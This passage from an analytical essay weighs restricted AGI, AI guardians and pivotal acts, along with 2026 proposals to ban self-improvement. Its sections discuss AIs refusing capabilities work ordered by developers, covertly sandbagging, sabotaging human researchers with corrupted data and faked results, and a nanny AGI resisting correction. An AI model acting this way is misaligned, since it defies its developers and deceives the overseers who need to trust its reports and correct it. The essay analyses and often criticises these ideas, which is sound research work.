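The AI may well have an advantage, though. It can experiment on copies of itself, and a reader of a later LessWrong post points out that the methods that produced the AI already work on systems like it. Its goals may also be simpler than human values and easier to pass on. Salib argues that if AIs solved alignment early, that would suggest the problem was easy enough for people to solve too. But passing on a simple goal, such as bending metal, could be much easier than building a machine that reliably does what humanity would want. For P3, a pause that ends when the AI solves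 its own version of the problem does little more than delay the successor.

### Refusing under orders

AI systems already help to build their successors. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and GPT-4 could explain Salib's argument in 2023. So an AI can state the risk without being disposed to act on it. Salib's argument is about systems that pursue their own goals, and people still direct most AI research. These examples therefore don't refute his argument, but it doesn't cover the automated research happening now. He acknowledges that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human level themselves.

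In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim addresses his argument for refusal partly to future AI systems, hoping they will listen where people have not. He tells them that by doing this research they would not really be improving themselves, because a company discards each model when it has a better one. He admits that the company can punish a model for refusing, or keep trying until it gets one that agrees.

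Refusing to build a successor conflicts with obeying the developer. If a model openly declines the work, its developer can retrain it or give the job to another model. If it pretends to cooperate but deliberately does bad work, it may delay the successor, but then nobody can trust its work on anything else, including safety. A company could instead train its models to refuse openly. That would be much better, but it would last only as long as the company wanted, so it would be a restriction that people had chosen.

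Some of Manheim's readers had seen AIs refuse in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In one, every AI was misaligned, and none would improve itself because none expected to control the result. In another, the American AI stopped helping to build more capable systems until people it trusted ran the laboratories, but was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. Humans played these AIs, so the exercises suggest little more than that refusal is a natural idea for a person in that position. Another reader expected training to favour AIs that held whatever beliefs made them productive, such as that their current methods would work well enough to align a successor.

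### Resisting an arms race together

One AI's refusal achieves little if another company's AI builds the successor. Salib thinks AIs could solve this problem better than people have. They might show each other their code, exact copies could predict each other's decisions, and at first only a few AIs might have to agree. He also suggests that each side in the race might gladly stop if it were sure the others would. In that case, the AIs would need only that assurance, not a way to punish cheating.

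AIs would find it difficult to trust each other to keep a pact against building successors, because a neural network's goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib gives the same reason why an AI cannot be sure what its successor will want. If AIs learned to read each other's goals well enough to trust a pact, they could probably read a successor's goals well enough to build one safely, and they would no longer need the pact. Copies of the same model could avoid the difficulty by assuming that they will all decide alike, but this wouldn't help with a rival company's model.

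The AIs would also have to deal with people, who could keep building better systems. Salib suggests that the AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage their hardware and fake results that lead nowhere. He presents this as a way that AI might save people from themselves, though nobody would have appointed the AIs to do so. A superintelligence might enforce the no-rival condition in much the same way, but these AIs would be weaker and would start earlier.

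### The AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposes an AGI that would keep the world under control while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that was good for them. He reasons that people can't halt technology and will become less and less able to monitor it, while it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage. He argues that a nanny should be much easier to build than a reliably friendly superintelligence. He also considers a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, which is a value judgement.

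The nanny would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and would control a huge force of robots. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its work, and would help abolish disease and scarcity. Nobody would command it once it was running, but its makers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

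The nanny is therefore meant to postpone superintelligence rather than prevent it permanently. Goertzel suggests that if nobody had found a safe way forward after 200 years, people could restart the nanny for another couple of centuries. His later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a nanny that prevents superintelligence permanently.

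Two parts of the plan look harder now than they did in 2011. Goertzel expected the first AGI to have goals that programmers could write down. He conceded that a system its designers understood poorly would be harder to turn into a nanny, and today's leading systems are of this kind. The nanny would also have to permit research into safe superintelligence while preventing anyone from building an unsafe one, though both would use much of the same knowledge.

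### The singleton and the single act

The nanny would be an example of what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its territory, so it could easily stop a race to build superintelligence. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. People might hardly notice the machine in daily life, because it could enforce a few background rules and leave everything else alone.

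Nothing guarantees that a singleton would end. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind control might make one permanently stable, and warns, "All the eggs are in one basket." If a country adopts a ruinous policy today, its people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would help under a bad singleton. A good one might preserve a variety of societies to reduce the danger.

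Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea would require much less of the AI. Its makers would order a limited system to take one decisive action, known as a pivotal act. The system's job would then be over, and its makers would not leave it in charge of the world. Arbital's wiki page *Pivotal act* defines such acts as ones that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The best-known example, which the page takes from a discussion between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo, is to build tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the air and melt every GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI.

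Its effects would have to last much longer. Companies can make new chips, so melting the existing ones would gain a few years unless the machines stayed active or people used the time to put something permanent in place. Machines that stayed active would be a guardian too, though a very simple one. In a discussion of *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, one participant preferred using AGI to create detailed computer emulations of human brains, and then run thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers. That wouldn't attack anyone's property, but the copies would still have to find a way to stop everyone else.

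A critic in the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that the idea replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one. Reducing the risk from AI might take many partial measures. Someone looking for a single decisive act would overlook all of these and would need technology that nobody has.

### The guardian's dilemma

A guardian has to stop every rival developer, including those with AGI of their own, and some of them may get past it if it is no more capable than their AGI. A guardian far more capable than that would itself be a superintelligence, which is what it was supposed to prevent. Goertzel calls his nanny only mildly superhuman, but he suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above apes, which would make it a superintelligence by the definition used here. He can't easily make it weaker, because his argument relies on that gap. When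 asked how the nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself, he compares it to a person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.

Defenders can answer that guarding takes less intelligence than this suggests. Police officers don't need to be smarter than every criminal if they control the roads. A guardian that moved first could seize the large data centres before anyone had a rival, and would then only have to detect new attempts. The single act takes even less intelligence, because a system could be superhuman at designing tiny machines and mediocre at everything else, much as AlphaFold is superhuman only at predicting protein structures.

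This is a good answer for a short period, but a long guardianship is more difficult. Small risks would add up, as they do for a barrier. If a hidden project had a 0.1% chance each year of getting past the nanny, the chance of that happening within 200 years would be about 18%. People would learn more about AI over that time, while the nanny's own rules would prevent it from improving quickly. A narrow system avoids this difficulty only if its one action has permanent effects, and the effects of melting chips are not permanent.

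The guardian would also have to be aligned. If people could make an AI trustworthy enough to rule the world, they would already have solved most of the problem that the guardian was meant to give them time for. Goertzel replies that it is much easier to build a system that keeps fixed goals and hardly changes than one whose goals survive repeated self-improvement. He is probably right, but the easier task still has to succeed the first time, because the guardian would resist correction unless it agreed that it had misunderstood its goals. Goertzel raises the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw just after the guardian starts running, but he offers no remedy.

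Even a guardian that worked perfectly would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Anyone who could use it to melt every GPU in the world could threaten to melt anyone's, and could probably destroy other things too. Goertzel considers the risk that the nanny's developers would secretly program it to obey only them. He thinks they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected it might torture them for the password. He also thinks an open, democratic, international project would reduce the danger. Fear of torture is a poor safeguard, because the developers would have the most powerful machine in the world to protect them. An open project is a better idea, but it requires governments to cooperate more closely than they do now.

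Goertzel's alternative is for one party to install the nanny without asking anyone else. Other states would have good reason to attack before it was ready, just as a declining power may attack a rising one. A public-spirited developer could avoid this danger by acting as a gentler guardian, competing with other developers by offering safe AGI. But Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, finds that even under idealised conditions such a developer could not minimise the harm from unrestricted products that profit-seeking firms might release. A guardian would probably have to use force, or have a government willing to use it on its behalf.

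Goertzel grants that the nanny is odious, but says that government is too, and that people accept it because the alternative is worse. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but people have learned to live with governments partly by replacing them. If people could easily replace the nanny, a rival developer could also get rid of it.

The case for a guardian AGI is strongest if someone is otherwise sure to build a superintelligence. A dangerous guardian might then be better than none, and AGI would be worth building for that purpose alone. If people could enforce a ban themselves, through treaties and inspections, they would not need to take the risk. Unfortunately, every developer can use the argument for a guardian. A company that believes its rivals are reckless can justify building AGI first to stop them, and its rivals can justify hurrying for the same reason.

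## Is AGI that may not improve itself worth building?

Most people who want AGI want it for better medicine, faster science and cheaper work, not as a guardian. P5 is the judgement that these benefits are not worth the risk if AGI is not allowed to improve itself, or if people would soon lose it.

It is fair to compare restricted AGI with tool AI, because people who gave up AGI would still have tool AI. If doctors using tool AI would find a cure in 2040 and restricted AGI would find it in 2035, the benefit of restricted AGI is having the cure five years earlier.

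### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A bot that bids in auctions has mainly autonomy, a small language model has mainly generality, and AlphaGo, which is extremely good at one game, has mainly intelligence. Aguirre thinks systems like these cause the fewest problems. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and need careful management. He thinks the real danger comes from systems that are high in all three, and wants governments to keep developers from building them, partly by limiting computing power.

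Taking away autonomy, generality or high intelligence shows why the combination matters. A brilliant general system without autonomy can write a plan for seizing a power grid, but a person has to carry it out. An autonomous system that is brilliant only at Go makes no plans outside Go. An autonomous general system of low intelligence can try things, but people will usually outwit it. A system with all three properties could form a plan, change its methods when something blocked it, and keep going without help.

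Aguirre defines tool AI as AI that is outside that region and that people can reliably control. People would make the important decisions, and developers would have to estimate the probability that the system exceeds its limits and justify the estimate. He does not think tool AI is safe in itself, and compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. But he argues that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

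His "full" AGI matches or exceeds top experts at nearly everything, which is a higher bar than the one used here. AGI at the level of a skilled person is closer to what he calls expert-competitive AI, which has significant but limited autonomy. He asks for enormous care with systems near the dangerous region, not a ban on all of them, so his scheme doesn't clearly rule out every restricted AGI.

The main thing restricted AGI adds to tool AI is autonomy. A general tool can already draft a contract or suggest an experiment, but somebody has to request the work, check it and act on it, so the tool's output depends on how many people are available to use it. Aguirre thinks there are plenty. He points out that the world has nuclear physicists and needs better tools for them more than it needs artificial ones. This argument is convincing for nuclear physics but less convincing for a district with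 one doctor for fifty thousand people, where a tool for doctors does little good and an AGI that could run a clinic by itself would be very valuable.

Aguirre concedes that without AGI people would wait longer for cures and for an end to ageing, and calls this "a real cost". But he also cites models by the economist Anton Korinek and collaborators in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of a job, then collapse once AI can do all of it, even though productivity keeps rising. If these models are right, some of AGI's extra output would come at the expense of workers, and most people would gain from it only if governments redistributed it.

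Developers also have to keep tool AI from becoming AGI. Aguirre admits that developers who push hard on one of the three properties tend to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He suggests training systems to be poor at planning, or building systems that answer questions except those about what to do. If neither works, a tool good enough to replace AGI might need only a little extra programming to become AGI, and the difference in risk between the two would be smaller than it looks.

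### Services instead of an agent

Drexler goes further than Aguirre and argues that AGI agents offer no compelling value. AI is valuable for the tasks it performs, and a large collection of separate services could perform the same ones. In his example, a service could draw on very broad knowledge of the world to translate better than any human, and still do nothing else. Someone who wanted a bridge could use one service to design it, another to estimate the price and a third to look for faults. The services could compete and check each other's work, which is harder to arrange inside a single agent.

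Drexler accepts that services would bring their own risks. They could make bad actors more powerful and help someone build the dangerous agents that the services were supposed to make unnecessary.

Drexler's substitute for AGI is also weaker in the world that P5 is about, where superintelligence must be prevented. His services can cover everything because one of them develops new services. That is automated AI research, which a serious ban on self-improvement would have to forbid. Engineers could still build new services themselves, but the collection would grow only as fast as they could work, and there would always be jobs that no service covered yet.

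Restricted AGI could fill those gaps by learning a new job from a manual, as a person does, if the restriction let it learn to run a clinic but not to train a better model.

### The benefits so far

Specialised systems already do a great deal without having to be general or act by themselves. They forecast the paths of hurricanes and help radiologists find breast cancer in mammograms, but people still decide whether to issue a warning or call a patient back. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes AlphaChip, a DeepMind system that lays out computer chips in hours rather than the weeks or months people need. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4.

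General models have produced a different kind of benefit. In 2026 they solved a run of long-standing open problems in mathematics, which Patel calls an avalanche. Nobody had to build a separate system for each branch of mathematics, so generality is clearly worth something. But a model that proves a theorem when a mathematician asks is still tool AI. It doesn't need to own a bank account or run a laboratory, and other people can check the proof.

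The comparison therefore supports general AI more than it supports AGI. Generality has proved useful, at least where answers are easy to check, but these examples provide little evidence of how much people would gain by letting a general system work unsupervised, which nobody can measure yet. The gain could be large in work such as running a hospital or a long series of experiments, where coordinating many small tasks is harder than doing any one of them.

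Existing tools also have a lot of unused potential. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that the models of GPT-4's generation were "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". If so, restricted AGI would add less to people's lives over the next few decades than its abilities suggest. But companies take years to learn to use a new tool, and they might learn to use AGI much faster because they could give it a job as they would a new employee.

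### The danger that a restriction leaves

AGI that never improved itself could still be dangerous. Nielsen argues that people worry too much about whether an AI will escape and too little about what it will enable them to do. Deep knowledge of the world is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons.

Nielsen's main worry is that science might find a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to kill most of humanity. He gives the example of someone who asks an AI for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. Training a model to refuse such requests gives only limited protection. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. There have been people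 who would make such a request, such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse. The cult had enough sarin to kill more than four million people, according to a historian Nielsen quotes, but lacked the competence to use it well.

Nielsen is writing about superintelligence, which could find such recipes much faster than a system at the level of a skilled person. But a thousand copies of a skilled virologist, available to anyone, would still be alarming. Tool AI also carries much of this danger, because a system that only answers questions can still provide a recipe. The danger counts against restricted AGI only to the extent that AGI increases it, for example by doing laboratory work that a cult would otherwise need trained members to do.

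The danger specific to restricted AGI is that the restriction fails and the system, or someone using it, builds a superintelligence.

### When building would pay

A simple model makes it possible to compare the benefit with the danger. Let b be the yearly benefit of restricted AGI beyond tool AI, T the number of years before people lose the system, p the chance of catastrophe that it adds, and L the loss if catastrophe happens. It might also remove some chance, d, of a catastrophe from another cause, such as a pandemic. Building it pays when

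bT + dL > pL,

which is the same as

p < bT/L + d.

Suppose d is zero and restricted AGI would make the world 5% better off each year for ten years, a total benefit of half a year of the world's welfare. If L is 40 years of welfare, roughly what the people now alive have left, the highest acceptable p is 0.5/40, or 1.25%. If L is 1,000 years, because future generations count too, it falls to 0.05%.

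Most of p probably comes from the chance that the restriction fails. Suppose a superintelligence built after such a failure had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The restriction's chance of ever failing could then be at most 2.5% if L is 40 years, and at most 0.1% if L is 1,000 years. The 0.1% limit is a very high standard for something that nobody has built before.

#### If people would soon lose it

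In the original LessWrong argument, AGI would be taken away shortly after people built it. Having it for such a short time makes building it much harder to justify.

| Time before people lose it | Highest acceptable p if L = 40 years | Highest acceptable p if L = 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.25% | 0.05% |
| 1 year | 0.125% | 0.005% |
| 1 month | 0.01% | 0.0004% |

The table is too pessimistic because it counts no benefit after the system is gone, when people would still have any cures it had found. Suppose the system ran for one year and made discoveries worth 1% of the world's welfare a year, which people using tool AI would have needed another 40 years to make. These discoveries would add 0.4 years of welfare to the 0.05 from using the system. With L at 40 years, the highest acceptable p would be about 1.1%, almost as high as for ten years of use without lasting discoveries.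 AGI could therefore be well worth having even if people soon lost it, provided they used it mainly for research.

The timing of the danger also matters. If the system is equally dangerous in every year it runs, losing it early reduces the risk and the benefit by the same proportion, so T makes no difference. T matters for dangers that come all at once, such as an escape during training, or that remain after the system is lost, such as a stolen copy. A thief might keep using the copy even after a law or a superintelligence had taken AGI away from its lawful users.

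People might need AGI less if the first superintelligence had already withdrawn into space. In *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, mkualquiera suggests that the superintelligence might end a pandemic as an easy precaution, because desperate people might interfere with it. Every problem it solved would reduce b, but it would be unwise to count on such help.

#### If it prevents other catastrophes

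When L is large, d matters far more than b. If L is 1,000 years, the ten years of benefits justify a risk of only 0.05%. If restricted AGI also removed a 0.5% chance of a catastrophic pandemic, the acceptable risk would rise to 0.55%, eleven times as much. People who care mainly about the distant future should therefore give little weight to promises of prosperity and ask whether restricted AGI would make the world safer. A guardian AGI would have the largest d if it worked.

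Tool AI could also provide some of this safety, for instance by detecting new viruses or finding flaws in software, so d includes only the safety that AGI would add beyond that.

### Lives now and lives later

Bostrom has defended both patience and haste, in papers that consider different groups of people. His 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", considered everyone who might ever live, and concluded that even a very long delay in developing technology can be best if it makes human extinction less likely. If a good future would last a billion years, waiting ten million years loses about 1% of it, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of losing everything by more than one percentage point.

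In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the only people who count are those alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and on average people now alive have about 40 years left. He supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

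(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is acceptable.

People could also wait while researchers made the superintelligence safer, but 2.5% of them would die each year. Bostrom calculates when the gain from waiting stops being worth those deaths. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best time to launch by his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, or a little over nine years if it starts at 50%.

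These figures don't apply to restricted AGI, because the 1,400 years come from superintelligence. If restricted AGI gave each person the equivalent of half a year of extra life, the same benefit as in the model above, Bostrom's inequality would be (1 − x) × 40.5 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 1.2%. If it gave people twenty more years, the limit would be 33%. So two people who agree about the ethics could still disagree about restricted AGI, because one expects it to greatly advance medicine and the other expects it to make office work cheaper.

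Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, because safety research would go fastest once researchers had the real system to study. This treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence. If people are never going to launch a superintelligence, they don't need research to make the launch safer, so much of the reason for hurrying to AGI disappears.

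Bostrom also describes a case that supports delaying superintelligence. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Specialised AI might produce such treatments, so anyone persuaded by his argument about mortality has a strong reason to put medical tools first.

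Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, criticises Bostrom's "single-minded focus on people alive today" as very uncharacteristic of him. Bostrom acknowledges this limit at the start of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he warns that other important factors would affect which timing was best overall. The two papers do not contradict each other, but a reader who cares about both present and future people has to decide how much weight each group deserves before following the advice of either.

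### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) compares the risk of extinction with the benefit of becoming richer. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but first exposes everyone to a one-time risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which he represents by a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of satisfaction. When γ is 2 or more, satisfaction cannot rise above a fixed limit, however high income gets.

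| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10% growth | For infinite income at once | For 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, unlimited wealth justifies hardly any more risk than fast growth does, because people already have most of the well-being that money can provide. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones describes extra years as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so they don't lose value the way extra money does.

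For restricted AGI, the first column applies if the system mainly makes goods and services cheaper, and the last applies if it mainly extends lives. But halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model. That is an enormous advance to expect from AGI at the level of a skilled person, especially after subtracting what tool AI would achieve anyway.

Given Jones's figures, a benefit of 5% a year is also a generous assumption. He values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, roughly six times what that person spends in a year. Five per cent of a year's welfare is worth about $12,500, or about 30% more spending. If restricted AGI raised spending by only 5%, b would be about 0.8%. With L at 40 years, ten years of that benefit would justify a risk of about 0.2% instead of 1.25%.

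In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases he considers, it would be worth spending at least 1% of output every year to reduce the danger from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. By the same valuation, a company whose AGI carried a 1% risk of death would have to give each person more than $100,000 worth of benefits to make up for it.

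When Jones's model gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only makes people richer, which agrees with "Astronomical Waste". If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. But this result comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people could have the same medicine a century later at much less risk, future generations would lose very little by the delay. Aguirre makes this argument for waiting. He also says that almost everyone would still get to enjoy the benefits, but people who died during a long wait would not.

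There is no good estimate of p for restricted AGI, so these models cannot settle P5, but they do show which beliefs support it. Someone who thinks p is around 5% should accept P5 unless restricted AGI would greatly lengthen lives or prevent other disasters. A person who thinks p is 0.1%, expects to keep the system for ten years and cares mainly about people now alive should reject P5. P5 is much easier to defend for those who give great weight to future generations, because for them almost any added risk is too high unless d is large.

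### Risk without consent

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation, whereas a company that builds AGI decides for eight billion people. Many would say that nobody may impose a risk of death on others without their agreement, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm.

Life expectancy calculations leave this concern out. Bostrom notes that the risk in his inequality could also stand for the share of people expected to die. A plan that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each would then pass the test, because it raises the average from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would find it acceptable. Jones points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people feel extinction is different.

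A rule that required everyone's consent would be too strict. Governments allow cars and power stations, which kill some people who never agreed to the risk. Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early breakthrough and the least to lose. A comfortable majority that chose to wait would therefore be choosing partly at their expense. Refusing to gamble on someone's behalf can reasonably be distinguished from killing them, but dying patients who would have taken the gamble still lose the chance.

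People usually accept imposed risks if they are small, if those exposed to them share the benefits, and if some accountable body could have said no. A private company's decision to build AGI does badly on the last condition, whatever its estimate of p. So the objection applies more strongly to companies that act alone than to restricted AGI itself. It would be much weaker if governments answerable to their citizens had approved the project, although people not yet born would still have had no say.

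The public seems unlikely to approve easily. Aguirre reports that overwhelming majorities say they want slower, more careful development and do not want AI that is smarter than humans. Bostrom himself thinks few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, even if winning also brought $10,000. But a person could easily reject smarter-than-human AI and still want restricted AGI for medical research. Bostrom also warns that people's stated preferences depend partly on how dangerous they believe AGI to be, so those preferences might change with the evidence.

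### If others will build it anyway

A developer may accept all of this and reply that refusing to build AGI would achieve nothing. Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes the usual response to any proposal to slow down as "if we're stopped, they are going to rush ahead", which Americans and the Chinese each say about the other. On this view, p for each developer is only the risk that its own system adds to an existing danger.

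How much one company reduces the risk by refusing to build AGI depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five companies build AGI and each system has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 7.8% if one company drops out, so the refusal removes nearly all of that company's 2%. The argument that one refusal makes little difference is much stronger if the danger comes from a discovery that all five would make at about the same time, because a fifth copy of the discovery adds almost nothing to the risk.

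If a company discounts the harm of building AGI because four rivals will build it anyway, it must also discount the benefit, because a fifth company would add little to medicine or science. Its remaining argument is that it would be more careful than its rivals, but every competitor can make that argument, just as every competitor can make the case for a guardian.

A refusal by the most careful company could still make matters worse if the work moved to less scrupulous developers, or to military projects with less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Bostrom lists both among the ways a pause might backfire. But a refusal could also slow the company's rivals, who would feel less pressure and have fewer of its ideas to copy. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how far ahead the company is.

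Pointing to rivals is least convincing as a defence of restricted AGI. If competitors are building AGI that may improve itself, a company that restricts its own system will not stop them from producing a superintelligence. It will probably fall behind, and will then be under strong pressure to remove the restriction. Keep the Future Human argues that such a race can end in only four ways: somebody stops it, one side wins and prevents the others from continuing, the sides destroy each other's ability to compete, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. A developer that is alone in restricting its AGI does little to make any of these less likely, except perhaps by showing that restricted AGI is useful enough for others to accept the same limit.

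If an agreement bound every developer, each country would be deciding whether the world should have AGI, so p would be the whole added risk and b the whole added benefit.

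## How could a limit on self-improvement be written and enforced?

An agreement binding every developer would need written rules and someone able to detect violations. P2 and P4 call for rules against building a superintelligence and against building AGI that can improve itself. A court could confirm a breach of the first rule only once a superintelligence existed, when prosecution would probably be too late. Drafters therefore also try to restrict what comes before it. They can forbid an activity, such as letting AI run AI research, or an ability, such as hacking without human help, and they can ration computing power.

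### Proposals from researchers and campaigners

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 arithmetic operations per model and cap the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Security features in the chips would help enforce the caps. Only a handful of companies make such chips, so he thinks governments could police the caps through the supply chain. Developers who combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system would also face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it did even if nobody had been careless. Developers of more limited systems could escape this liability, which would give companies a financial reason to prefer tool AI.

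In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre heads, published a statement that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how to recognise a forbidden project. In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the statement to support a moratorium on building AI data centres. That is a cruder limit on computing power, but inspectors could check it by looking at building sites.

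*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the British campaign group ControlAI, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and, in the meantime, AI systems that improve other AI systems. MIRI went further in 2025 with a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and would restrict research that brings superintelligence closer. States would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s.

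Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on deterrence instead of a treaty. If a state sees a rival making a bid for AI dominance, they expect it to sabotage the bid, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking the rival's data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

### What governments did in 2026

On 21 September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, with 22 signatories including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment, and governments to coordinate common standards. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability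 thresholds. The call bans nothing and does not mention self-improvement, and nobody signed it for the United States or China.

Two other appeals that month did ask for limits on self-improvement. One came from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, and the other, on 24 September, from AI Safety Connect, a forum on AI risk for diplomats and researchers. Türk wrote in an open letter on 14 September that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) reports that he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once, until research had made it safe.

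Legislators went further than national leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in Congress on 23 September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Representative Ro Khanna announced another bill a few days later. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity.

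In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. The draft (*Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*) would make it a crime to develop superintelligence or pursue automated AI research. ControlAI presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement (*UK ASI Draft Bill*). The bill is unlikely to pass, because bills from individual members very rarely become law (Out-Law News, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*) and the government will not support this one. The government is, however, exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, for both points about the government). ControlAI also promotes a separate amendment, which might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*).

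Two bipartisan US bills would increase federal oversight of AI without banning anything. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The other, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have federal evaluators track how far AI systems can develop later models by themselves. The evaluators could ask companies how much of that work nobody reviews, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development.

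| Proposal | What it forbids | Trigger | Means of checking | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's caps | Training or running AI above a set amount of computing power | 10^27 operations in training, 10^20 per second in use | Reports of computing power used, security features in chips | Essay, 2025 |
| October 2025 statement | Superintelligence, until it is safe and has public support | None given | None given | Open statement |
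| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence for 20 years, and AI that improves AI | Dangerous abilities, computing power | Licences, then an international body | Campaign plan, 2024 |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, some AI research | 10^24 operations in training | Chip registers, inspections | Draft, 2025 |
| Deterrence | Nothing in law | A state believes a rival is close to dominance | Spying | Strategy paper, 2025 |
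| Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks | Abilities of the system | New federal agency | Unveiled in September 2026 |
| Khanna's bill | Self-improvement without approval | The activity itself | Auditors inside laboratories | Announced in September 2026 |
| ControlAI's UK bill | Superintelligence, automated AI research | AI doing research with "material autonomy" | Registers of who buys computing power | Introduced, without government support |
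| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing | None | Federal tests and requests for company data | Introduced in the House |

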